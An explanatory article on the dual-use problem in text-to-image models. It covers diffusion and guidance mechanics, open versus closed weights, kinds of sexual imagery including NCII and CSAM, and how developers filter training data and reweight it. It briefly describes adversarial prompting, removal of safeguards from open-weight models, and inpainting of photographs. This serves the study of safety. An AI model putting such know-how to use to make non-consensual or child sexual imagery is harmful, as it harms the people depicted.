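# The Dual-Use Problem in Image Generation: Ordinary and Sexual Images from the Same Models

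## What dual-use means for image generators

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models to make illustrations, posters, slides, game art and photorealistic portraits, and some also make nude and sexual pictures. Some of those sexual pictures are lawful, while others are abuse of real adults or of children. Image generation counts as a dual-use technology because the same ability to depict people serves all of these purposes.

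### Where the term comes from

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced it to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which applied it to products that also have legitimate uses. In 2004 the National Research Council, an American advisory body, defined it as most people still understand it, as a technology meant for civilians that armed forces can also use. Military technology can also lead to civilian products, as when the microwave oven grew out of the magnetrons that amplified radar signals in the Second World War. Governments usually address this kind of dual use through export control, deciding who may buy the equipment.

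Biologists then extended the term to research. In 2001 Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed every mouse without immunity and every vaccinated mouse. The work might have helped control rodent plagues, but *Dual-use decision making* recounts that related poxviruses infect humans and that someone might have applied the findings to one of those. The National Research Council's 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for such cases. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) summarizes its meaning as beneficial life-science research whose results others could misuse to cause harm. Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and equipment, but according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the research itself became the concern with the 2004 report.

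An image generator resembles both dual-use equipment and dual-use research. It is a large file of numbers that a developer can keep on its own servers, much as a manufacturer can decline to ship a machine. Once the developer publishes the file, anyone can copy it, and recalling it is about as impractical as recalling a journal article.

The sexual case differs from these precedents because many sexual pictures are lawful. In biology the harmful use is easier to identify, since nobody defends a right to release a lethal virus. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026), an interview study of 28 people who make sexual content with AI, points out that American law protects such content as free speech, except for obscene material, images of real people made without their consent, and images of children. A developer therefore cannot assume that separating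 sexual pictures from ordinary ones also separates harmful pictures from harmless ones, because only some sexual pictures are harmful.

For image generators, "dual-use" works better as a description than as a judgment. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens distinguish a descriptive sense of the term, a regulatory sense that justifies measures such as export controls, and a moral sense. They argue that the moral sense fails because one cannot judge a technology without looking at who uses it, for what purpose, and with what effect on whom. They write about quantum technology, but their argument applies to image models with little change.

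OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a model that edits pictures more consistently and keeps more of the original detail when a user changes the setting or style. The card also warns of "heightened realism that could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes", including sexual ones. A deepfake is a fabricated picture of a real person that can pass for genuine. A model's ability to preserve a face helps both someone who wants a better background for a family portrait and someone who wants to humiliate a former partner.

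### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They learn to do this from captioned pictures. For the experiments in *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled 168 million images from twelve public collections and had another AI model write a long caption for each. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of portraits, landscapes, artworks, posters and slides. The team runs these images through a series of filters, one of which removes NSFW images ("not safe for work", a loose label for nudity, sexual content and sometimes violence).

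Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, divide a text-to-image model into three building blocks:

- The **text encoder** turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Early models used small encoders trained to match captions with images, while many recent ones use a full language model.
- The **autoencoder** compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture.
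- The **denoising network** does the drawing. It works on the latent and follows the encoded prompt.

The autoencoder reduces the computation needed. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the data in a digital picture records detail the eye hardly notices, and that earlier diffusion models used enormous computing power on it. They ran the whole diffusion process in the autoencoder's compressed space, and their design became the basis of Stable Diffusion, the best-known early model that anyone could download. The autoencoder of Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of a picture sixteenfold, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each containing several numbers.

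Training repeats one small exercise an enormous number of times. The program takes a picture from the collection and compresses it into a latent $z$. It draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes it in at a randomly chosen strength $t$, from barely visible to overwhelming, which gives a spoiled latent $z_t$. The denoising network receives the spoiled latent, the strength and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce the average squared error:

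$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the network's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise and noise strengths. The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. If almost none of the picture is visible, the caption "a red bus on a bridge" is the best clue to what it shows, and the network can predict the noise well only if it has learned what red buses and bridges look like.

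To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the latent, the program removes part of it, and the process repeats with the slightly cleaner result. Zeng and colleagues use 250 such steps; other systems use far fewer or several times as many. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, cross-attention lets each region of the unfinished picture draw on the most relevant words of the prompt at every step. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into a full-size image in a single pass. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The procedure is the same for every subject, whether the picture is of a cathedral or a nude.

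### Classifier-free guidance

A network that merely predicts noise tends to follow its prompt too loosely. The common cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they occasionally replace the caption with a blank, chosen at random, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a description and without one. During generation the program asks for both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them. In the form that *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives, with the notation adapted to the formula above:

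$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $z_t$ is the noisy latent at the current step.
- $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the blank that stands in for it.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ is the noise that the network predicts when it has the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$ is its prediction without one. (The strength $t$ is an input to both, left out for brevity.)
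- $s$ is the guidance scale, a number that the person running the model sets.
- $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the combined prediction that the program actually uses.

The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution. With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, with $s = 1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger $s$ pushes the picture further toward the description than that prediction would. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.55 with it. At a scale of 12, the value Zeng and colleagues use, the combined prediction is 0.50 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.10. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$, which matches the formula above when $s = 1 + w$. They found that stronger guidance gives better individual pictures but less variety among them.

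Guidance can steer a trained model toward a concept without further training. It applies simple arithmetic to the model's predictions as the model runs and does not change its parameters.

Most leading systems now use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, but it still generates images step by step from noise and a prompt. Models built into chatbots may instead generate a picture piece by piece, the way they generate text, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes. Others may combine a text-generating model with a diffusion component, a hybrid that *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) lists among current designs.

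### Closed weights, open weights and fine-tuning

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights. The i1 model has three billion of them. The developer's decision about who gets the file of weights determines which safeguards can work afterwards.

With closed weights, the model file stays on the developer's servers. Users send a prompt and receive a picture, and the developer can check both. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Images 2.5, with separate checks on the request before generation, on the text and any uploaded images, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. With open weights, anyone can download the file, run it at home and change it. Zeng and colleagues reserve the term "fully open" for models whose training data and code are also public, and note that many developers who publish weights don't disclose their data recipes.

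*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed and an open release from 2022. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 in April as a closed service with filters on its training data, prompts and outputs. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, a license, a user agreement and an NSFW filter. Kamachee and colleagues judge usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model, since the developer never sees what people do with their copies. Users can also remove a filter that ships with the model.

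Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of images. An illustrator might fine-tune a model on her own drawings so that new pictures match her style. Creţu and colleagues also describe personalization, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one subject from a handful of photographs so the user can place that subject in new scenes. The subject may be a dog, a handbag or a person, and the technique works whether or not the person agreed. Fine-tuning normally requires access to the model's weights, although some companies offer it for closed models on their own servers.

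### Kinds of nude and sexual images

Filters often lump very different pictures together as NSFW. At least four categories need separate treatment.

**Nudity that is not sexual** includes life drawing, classical sculpture, anatomical plates, photographs of skin disease and pictures of breastfeeding. Some definitions of sexual content fail to exclude it. Mink and colleagues count as sexual any material that depicts "sexual acts, erogenous zones, or is intended to be sexually arousing". Taken literally, "erogenous zones" would cover pictures of breastfeeding and much museum sculpture. They almost certainly don't intend this, since they mention the algorithmic suppression of nudity in art as a concern. A more useful test for judging safeguards is whether a picture shows a sexual act or is meant to arouse. By that test, a nude may not be sexual at all, though a picture of fully clothed people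 may be.

**Adult sexual content** depicts adults who consented or adults who do not exist. Two of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed are sex workers who generate pictures of themselves. In the United States, such material is lawful unless it is obscene under the test from the 1973 Supreme Court case *Miller v. California*. A work is obscene if the average person would find that it appeals to prurient interest, is offensive, and lacks literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mink and colleagues call the American definition notoriously vague and note that officials once used obscenity rules to bar AIDS education that might "promote, or encourage" homosexual activity.

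**Non-consensual intimate imagery** (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Mink and colleagues take their definition of AI-generated NCII from the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate depictions of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The same image can be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person consented, and no one can determine that from the image alone. Mink and colleagues also found no technical specification for when a generated "person" counts as a real and recognizable one.

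**Child sexual abuse material** (CSAM) is any image that shows a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct, according to the American definition that Mink and colleagues cite. The term covers AI-generated material. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. Creţu and colleagues report that laws around the world already criminalize photographic AI-generated material that reproduces the likeness of real children, while laws on drawings and other fictional depictions vary by country. It can also be hard to establish the age of a person who never existed, and human raters disagree considerably about which AI-generated people are children.

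Mink and colleagues group NCII and CSAM together as non-consensual content and use "AI-generated sexual content" for everything sexual that is neither. Both lack consent, but a safeguard can work against one and have no effect on the other, so any evaluation of a safeguard has to consider them separately.

### Three aims that safeguards may serve

A developer who wants a "safe" image model may want no nudity, no sexual content, or no abuse, meaning no non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and no child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies often pursue more than one of these aims. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI set out to prevent erotic imagery in general and separately listed heightened protections against NCII. Companies do not always separate them. Mink and colleagues report that after the attorneys general of 48 American states asked platforms and payment companies to help reduce abusive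 content, some firms cut off sites that hosted models for making NCII, while others restricted all sexual content.

A safeguard can exclude nudity without excluding sexual content. A program that scans finished pictures for exposed body parts and blocks the pictures that show them will, if it works, keep nudity out of a developer's service. It will not meet the needs of a developer who wants to exclude sexual content, because it will pass a picture of a clothed couple in a sexual act and block a breastfeeding picture that this developer would allow.

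A developer might train a filter to block sexual acts and arousing poses but allow artistic and medical nudes. This suits a service that allows nudity but not sexual content. The filter would also allow a plain, unposed nude with the face of somebody's colleague. If the colleague never agreed to it, the image is NCII, and the filter has missed an abusive image while working as designed.

Creţu and colleagues test removing pictures of children from the training data, which is meant to prevent a model from combining learned concepts of children and sex to produce abuse images. Even if the method worked perfectly, the model could still produce sexual images of adults. That is acceptable to a developer who permits adult content but not to one who wants no sexual content, and the method would not protect adults whose likenesses are used in sexual images.

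Removing all images of people from the training data could satisfy all three aims. Creţu and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Nichol and colleagues, whose model could then not generate any people, harmful or benign. Such a model could not provide pictures of people for wedding invitations, news stories or first-aid leaflets.

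## Why a model that can draw people can also draw sexual images

A model that draws people well can already do most of what a sexual image requires. How much more it needs to learn depends on the kind of image.

### What a picture of a person requires

To draw a person, the denoising network must get many things right at once. The table lists the main ones, with ordinary pictures that depend on them.

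| What the model must draw | Ordinary pictures that need it | Do sexual pictures need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Body proportions | Figure studies, sports photographs | Yes |
| Pose and balance | Dancers, climbers | Yes |
| Skin | Swimmers, close portraits | Yes, and usually more of it |
| Light on a body | Studio portraits | Yes |
| Cloth | Fashion, historical costume | Often, since many show partly dressed people |
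| Faces and expressions | Almost any portrait | Usually |
| Contact between bodies | An embrace, a judo throw | Yes, if they show more than one person |
| Intimate anatomy | Medical plates, some art | Only if they show nudity |
| Sexual acts | Little beyond sex education | Only if they are explicit |

Most ordinary pictures of people don't require a model to draw intimate anatomy or sexual acts, and neither do some sexual ones. A suggestive picture of a clothed adult relies on pose, expression and lighting, all of which a model can learn from film posters and dance photography. A simple nude requires intimate anatomy, and an explicit scene requires sexual acts as well. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) also requires the likeness of a real person, which a model must be able to draw for family portraits too.

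### How a model combines what it learned separately

No training collection shows every combination that users may ask for. Models cope because they can often combine concepts that they saw only separately, an ability that researchers call compositional generalization. Suppose a model trains on three kinds of picture and never sees a fourth:

| | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | in training | in training |
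| **Blue** | in training | left out |

A model can learn what a change of colour does from the difference between red and blue circles, and what a change of shape does from the difference between red circles and red triangles. A model that has only memorized these pictures cannot draw a blue triangle, but one that has learned both changes can do so by recolouring the red triangle or reshaping the blue circle, even though its training pictures include no blue triangles.

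Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran this experiment with shape, colour and size. Each property had two values, which gave eight combinations. They trained diffusion models on a large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in one property, then tested whether the models could generate the other four. They used short codes instead of written prompts so that errors in interpreting text could not affect the result. The distance between two combinations is the number of properties in which they differ, so a small red triangle is one step from the nearest training example and a small blue triangle is two.

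The model learned the unseen combinations closest to those in its training data first. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but the figures were mostly red, the majority colour in training, until about the tenth. Blue appeared around the twentieth pass in combinations one step away from the training data, and around the fortieth in the small blue triangle.

That last ability arrived suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. A small blue triangle is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right, so one lagging property holds back the whole. In their simplified account, a model has a probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ basic abilities at every time step, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is:

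$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n$$

If $p = 0.1$ and there are three abilities, the chance of having a given ability is 41% after 5 steps, 65% after 10 and 96% after 30. The chance of having all three after the same numbers of steps is 7%, 28% and 88%.

If large image models behave in a similar way, improving how they draw skin or natural poses for ordinary use will also improve every combination that includes them, including sexual images. A developer might also test for an unwanted combination early in training, find nothing, and then see it appear later.

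Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models, and compare their coloured shapes to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience. When they repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, the order of learning partly held. Large models also fail at some combinations. When prompted for animals in unnatural colours, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the lizards and goldfish correctly, but for a panda it changed the background or the lighting instead.

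The same grid applies to people. Suppose a collection shows clothed people in both paintings and photographs, but nudes only in paintings. The empty cell is a photographic nude, and a model may well be able to fill it. Creţu and colleagues, in their work on filtering out children, similarly count sculptures and paintings as depictions because a model could combine a body shape learned from sculpture with the texture of real skin.

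### GLIDE, a model without people

One way to prevent such combinations is to remove people from the training data. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters, but worried that releasing it without safeguards would make convincing deepfakes much easier to produce. They instead released a smaller model with 300 million parameters, which they trained on several hundred million internet images after filtering out those that contained people.

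The filter is a classifier trained on several thousand hand-labelled images and set to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden. The final version missed nobody in a check of 1,024 further images.

The researchers then tested the finished model with adversarial prompts and never got a recognizable human. Creţu and colleagues took this as a sign that removing people is sufficient to stop misuse by prompting. Besides losing ordinary pictures of people, the filtered model drew an orange triangle and the recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the full data, a difference Nichol and colleagues attributed to its smaller training set.

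Even this separation was incomplete. When the researchers connected the filtered model to CLIP, a public program that scores how well a picture matches a caption, the pair produced face-like objects for the prompt "a happy person". CLIP was trained on unfiltered images, so it could steer the generator toward faces. This added little to what people could already do, since CLIP often gave more recognizable results with another public generator.

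### Editing photographs

The filtered GLIDE model could still edit pictures by inpainting, in which a user erases part of a picture and describes what should fill the gap. Nichol and colleagues trained for this by erasing random regions of training pictures and having the model restore them. Their full model could put a white hat on a man or flowers in a room, matching the light and style of the surroundings. They listed possible misuse of inpainting in the filtered model as a subject for further research. If a user supplies a photograph of a person, a model can help falsify it even if it can't draw people.

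Editing clothes, like drawing bodies, is a dual-use ability. A shop's virtual fitting program takes a customer's photograph and replaces her coat with a summer dress. The program has to keep the face, pose and lighting the same and invent the arms and shoulders that the coat covered. Removing the clothes altogether is the same kind of edit, though it differs in how much skin the program invents and in whether the person agreed.

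Whether the image is ordinary or sexual, the model has to invent the body under a coat because the photograph doesn't show it. This does little to protect the victim of a fabricated nude, because viewers recognize the victim's face.

### Sexualized pictures that nobody asked for

Because the abilities are shared, an innocent prompt can also produce a sexualized picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the model did this, although the company had tried to filter the most explicit images out of its training data. The prompts included a person enjoying a picnic in the park, two men chasing a woman, and a close view of a woman called Sarah looking shocked. Each could occasionally produce suggestive or borderline "racy" pictures, OpenAI's word for content that may include nudity or sex. The company saw this across genders, but most clearly in images of women.

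OpenAI's remedy used a classifier that it had trained to recognize racy images. If the classifier flagged a finished picture, the system submitted the prompt again and steered the new attempt away from whatever might trigger the classifier. The technique derives from classifier guidance, an older relative of the classifier-free kind. In the standard form that Nichol and colleagues give, the program adds a term that pulls the picture toward a chosen class. Reversing the sign pushes it away:

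$$\hat{\mu} = \mu - s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{racy}\mid z_t)$$

- $\mu$ is the centre of the range from which the program would ordinarily draw the next, slightly cleaner latent, and $\Sigma$ describes the width of that range.
- $\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{racy}\mid z_t)$ is the direction in which small changes to the current latent $z_t$ would most increase the classifier's racy score.
- $s$ sets the strength of the push, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the corrected centre.

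OpenAI reports that the rate of unintended racy output, on a set of prompts designed to provoke it, fell to 0.7% for the launched version. That version also had other safeguards, including rewritten prompts, so the figure does not isolate the effect of steering. The figure also depends on what OpenAI's classifiers recognize as racy.

The tendency has persisted after DALL·E 3. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced one source of it to reward models, programs that score the quality of generated pictures. Developers use these scores to select training data, fine-tune generators and choose among finished pictures. The researchers took harmless prompts, such as one for a photo of a woman holding a cellphone, and kept them unchanged while repeatedly adjusting the starting noise, with the sole aim of raising the picture's score. With PickScore, a reward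 model trained on users' choices between pictures, the share of pictures that a classifier labelled NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. This count is broad because it includes everything the classifier did not label neutral.

Plain generation shows a similar gap. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 for front-facing photos of men and women. Both versions gave women more exposed skin around the neck, shoulders and chest, and an automatic detector flagged the images of women more often. Bias in the detector may explain part of such a gap. OpenAI suspected that its own training filter had learned a bias of this kind, in addition to the larger amount of sexualized imagery of women in public data.

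Human raters avoid that problem, but their results are less consistent. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, showed 60 women and non-binary people a total of 1,200 images made from descriptions such as "a woman with a straight nose". On a six-point scale from safe to NSFW, 22% of the ratings fell in the half closer to NSFW. Neutral descriptions of women produced some of the least sexualized images, significantly less sexualized than those from flattering descriptions of men. Images from unflattering descriptions, such as one mentioning a hooked nose, tended to score higher for every gender. In the other two studies the problem affects women more, but the wording of a prompt can evidently matter more than the gender it specifies.

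### What explicit training pictures add

One objection is that a model can't learn intimate anatomy from photographs of clothed people. If it needs explicit examples to draw explicit detail, the two abilities overlap only in part, and a developer could remove the part specific to sexual images.

The toy experiments support the objection up to a point. A model must learn each concept before it can combine them, so one that has never seen blue cannot draw a blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues varied how many examples of a combination the training data contained, from none to 300. The model learned to change colour from about ten examples, but learned to change shape only above a certain threshold. They conclude that an imperfect filter can work if it keeps an unwanted concept below the number of examples at which learning begins. However, keeping a concept below about ten examples is difficult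 in a collection of millions.

Results from full-size models give the objection less support. Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered data, but *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that it still produced nudity on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. Dinkar and colleagues tested F-Lite, which its developers describe as trained only on safe-for-work images, and found that its ratings did not differ significantly from those of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged and found that 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe.

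None of these results proves that the models produced nudity by combining what they learned from non-sexual images. Filters miss images, and a few explicit pictures left in the data would explain some of the output equally well. The measures also mix nudity with milder or different content. A rater may give a picture of a tight dress a 4 out of 6, and a model can draw that without training on any explicit images.

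Evidence from inside trained models also suggests a partial overlap. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared how successive layers of the text encoder represent a concept such as nudity in text-to-video models, which are close relatives of image generators. At most depths the concept was entangled with unrelated content, but at certain depths it was much more clearly separate. This finding concerns how the model represents a request, which may be easier to isolate than the skill of drawing skin or a pose.

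The objection is therefore strongest for explicit sexual acts, which ordinary image collections seldom show. It is weaker for nudity, since paintings and medical pictures show the anatomy, and it hardly applies to suggestive pictures of clothed people. For NCII, removing explicit pictures from the training data may make a fabricated nude less realistic, but the model can still reproduce the victim's face.

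## Filtering sexual images out of the training data

Developers can first separate sexual images from ordinary ones before training, through data filtering. This means removing chosen kinds of images from the training data so that the model never learns from them. Hundreds of millions of images are too many for people to check, so developers sort them with a classifier, a program that assigns images to categories.

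### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI explained its filters in a 2022 post about DALL·E 2, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned internet images. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content, and it reused the procedure it had developed for GLIDE:

1. Write a specification of what belongs in each category.
2. Collect a few hundred examples per category, including images that belong in it and images that don't.
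3. Train a classifier on these and improve it through active learning, in which the program picks out the images that people should label next.
4. Run the finished classifier over the whole collection.

Active learning saves labour, since a random sample would contain few sexual images to learn from. OpenAI used two versions of it. The first dealt with false alarms, harmless images that the classifier flags by mistake. The team set the classifier loosely enough to flag nearly every sexual image along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, which gave the classifier examples of what not to flag and spared the labellers some unpleasant viewing. But this method can't find sexual images that the classifier misses, because nobody looks at the images it doesn't flag.

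The second version dealt with those misses. OpenAI trained hundreds of copies of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each copy on the images it had not trained on. If the copies tended to classify a sexual image as harmless, the team searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too. The searches ran on many processors at once, so this step took minutes.

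To test the filtering, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The second generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. The post gives no rates for this comparison.

### Misses and false alarms

A classifier scores each image for sexual content, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter removes an image. A stricter threshold catches more sexual images but also removes more acceptable ones, so no threshold is right for every purpose. Two measures describe this trade-off: recall is the share of sexual images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught images that are sexual.

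OpenAI prioritized recall because it reasoned that teaching a model more later, through fine-tuning, is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

That sounds like a poor classifier, but a good one can give the same result when sexual images are rare. Suppose a collection of one million images contains 10,000 sexual ones. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds might compare like this:

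| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images caught | 9,000 (90%) | 9,900 (99%) |
| Sexual images missed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Acceptable images removed | 4,950 (0.5%) | 39,600 (4%) |
| Share of the collection removed | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 65% | 20% |

The strict filter wrongly removes only one acceptable image in 25, but four-fifths of the images it removes are acceptable because the collection has 99 acceptable images for every sexual one. Tightening the threshold catches another 900 sexual images but also removes another 34,650 acceptable ones. The strict filter misses more sexual images as the collection grows, and would leave 30,000 in a collection of 300 million.

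Another way to reduce misses is to combine classifiers. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 103.8 million captioned images, from which the researchers removed any picture flagged by at least one of three NSFW classifiers. Classifiers tend to overlook different images, so together they miss fewer than any one alone, but their false alarms also add up. This rule removed 1.19 million images. The researchers removed another 1.29 million because they were missing from a vetted edition of LAION, a huge public index of captioned web images and one of the collection's sources. Together, the two steps removed 2.1% of the pool. Aubin and colleagues then checked the 100 nearest neighbours of some known NSFW images and found nothing more to remove. They acknowledge that their cautious rule may discard safe pictures.

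NSFW filtering is now common in data preparation. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a filter for sexual, violent and other offensive material alongside filters for blur, rotation and duplicates. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using an off-the-shelf NSFW classifier.

### Fewer pictures of women

OpenAI compared the two GLIDE models and found an unintended side effect of filtering. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the original data generated more men than women, while the model trained on filtered data generated almost only men.

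To measure the effect more widely, OpenAI compared how often words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The filters judged only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so changes in word frequency indicate what kinds of picture the filters removed. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suspected that internet collections contain more sexualized pictures of women than of men, so even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. It also suspected that its classifier mistook ordinary pictures of women for sexual ones.

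Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the second possibility. They ran three publicly available classifiers on photographs that they took to be safe for work, so that every flag counted as a false alarm. In the first of two test sets, which contained 11,106 captioned images from the web, each classifier flagged women more often than men:

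| Classifier | Where people have used it | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | To filter RedCaps, a public collection of captioned images | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | Supplied with the LAION-5B collection for users who want to filter it | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance | To check finished pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5; a similar method filtered the LAION-400M collection | 5.5% | 4.1% |

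The gap between women and men was smaller in the second set, which contained everyday photographs. CLIP-classifier flagged 5.1% of the women and 0.8% of the men, while CLIP-distance flagged both at about the same rate. Many of the wrongly flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera.

The researchers also estimated which parts of a picture most influenced whether it was flagged. For CLIP-classifier, it was usually the face, especially a woman's. In one photograph, the influential area was around a woman's face, although the man next to her wore much less. The same classifier wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. CLIP-distance, by contrast, flagged pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

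Age made a difference too. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children up to 14, and many of the children the classifiers flagged were babies wearing only a nappy or no clothes. All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, though the samples contained about eight times as many people with lighter skin.

The audit can't rank the classifiers, because Leu and colleagues did not measure how many NSFW images each one missed. They had no reliable set of such images to test with and saw ethical problems in collecting one. A classifier with few false alarms may let more NSFW images through. Some of the web pictures that the researchers assumed were safe may also have been NSFW. Even so, a gap between 18.5% for women and 0.7% for men would matter for a training collection. The first test set contains 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of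 men, and filtering it with CLIP-classifier would reduce women's share from 36% to about 32%.

### Correcting the balance by reweighting

OpenAI corrected the imbalance left by filtering by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In OpenAI's example, the original collection is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Doubling the training error for each dog picture restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

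Real collections have no tidy list of categories to correct one at a time. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier, on equal numbers of images from the original and the filtered collection, to guess which of the two an image came from. It converted the guess into a weight for each image $x$:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the probability that it came from the filtered one is 0.2, and its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one, so each one that remains after filtering is counted as four.

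The formula gives the same result for the cats and dogs example. Dogs make up half of the original collection and a third of the filtered one, so a classifier that recognizes only the species should give a dog picture a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of coming from the original. Its weight is therefore 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75, so a dog picture again counts twice as much as a cat picture.

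The method works only if the second classifier is not too accurate. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every image the filter kept the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, built on a small version of CLIP, that could recognize broad kinds of picture but not reproduce the filter's individual decisions.

After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its images for the problem prompts came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Filtering had reduced the count of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. With the weights applied, one count was about 1% lower than before filtering and the other about 1% higher. It is unclear which was lower, because OpenAI's post is inconsistent about the order of the two words.

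Reweighting restores the data's original proportions but doesn't replace the images that the filter removed. If a filter removes most photographs of women at the beach, reweighting gives more influence to the remaining photographs of women, nearly all of which may show them dressed for the office. Reweighting also doesn't correct bias that was in the data before filtering. The unfiltered model already generated more male chief executives than female ones, and a perfect correction would only restore that imbalance.

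### Narrower filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for subcategories it considered especially important, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI, this left more images to train on and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

The drawback was that the model was better able to depict nudity. The early version of DALL·E 3 could still make sexual pictures, and OpenAI relied on refusals, blocklists and checks on finished pictures to stop them. This approach is reasonable for a developer that runs its own service, but less suitable for an open-weight model, since users can remove these safeguards.

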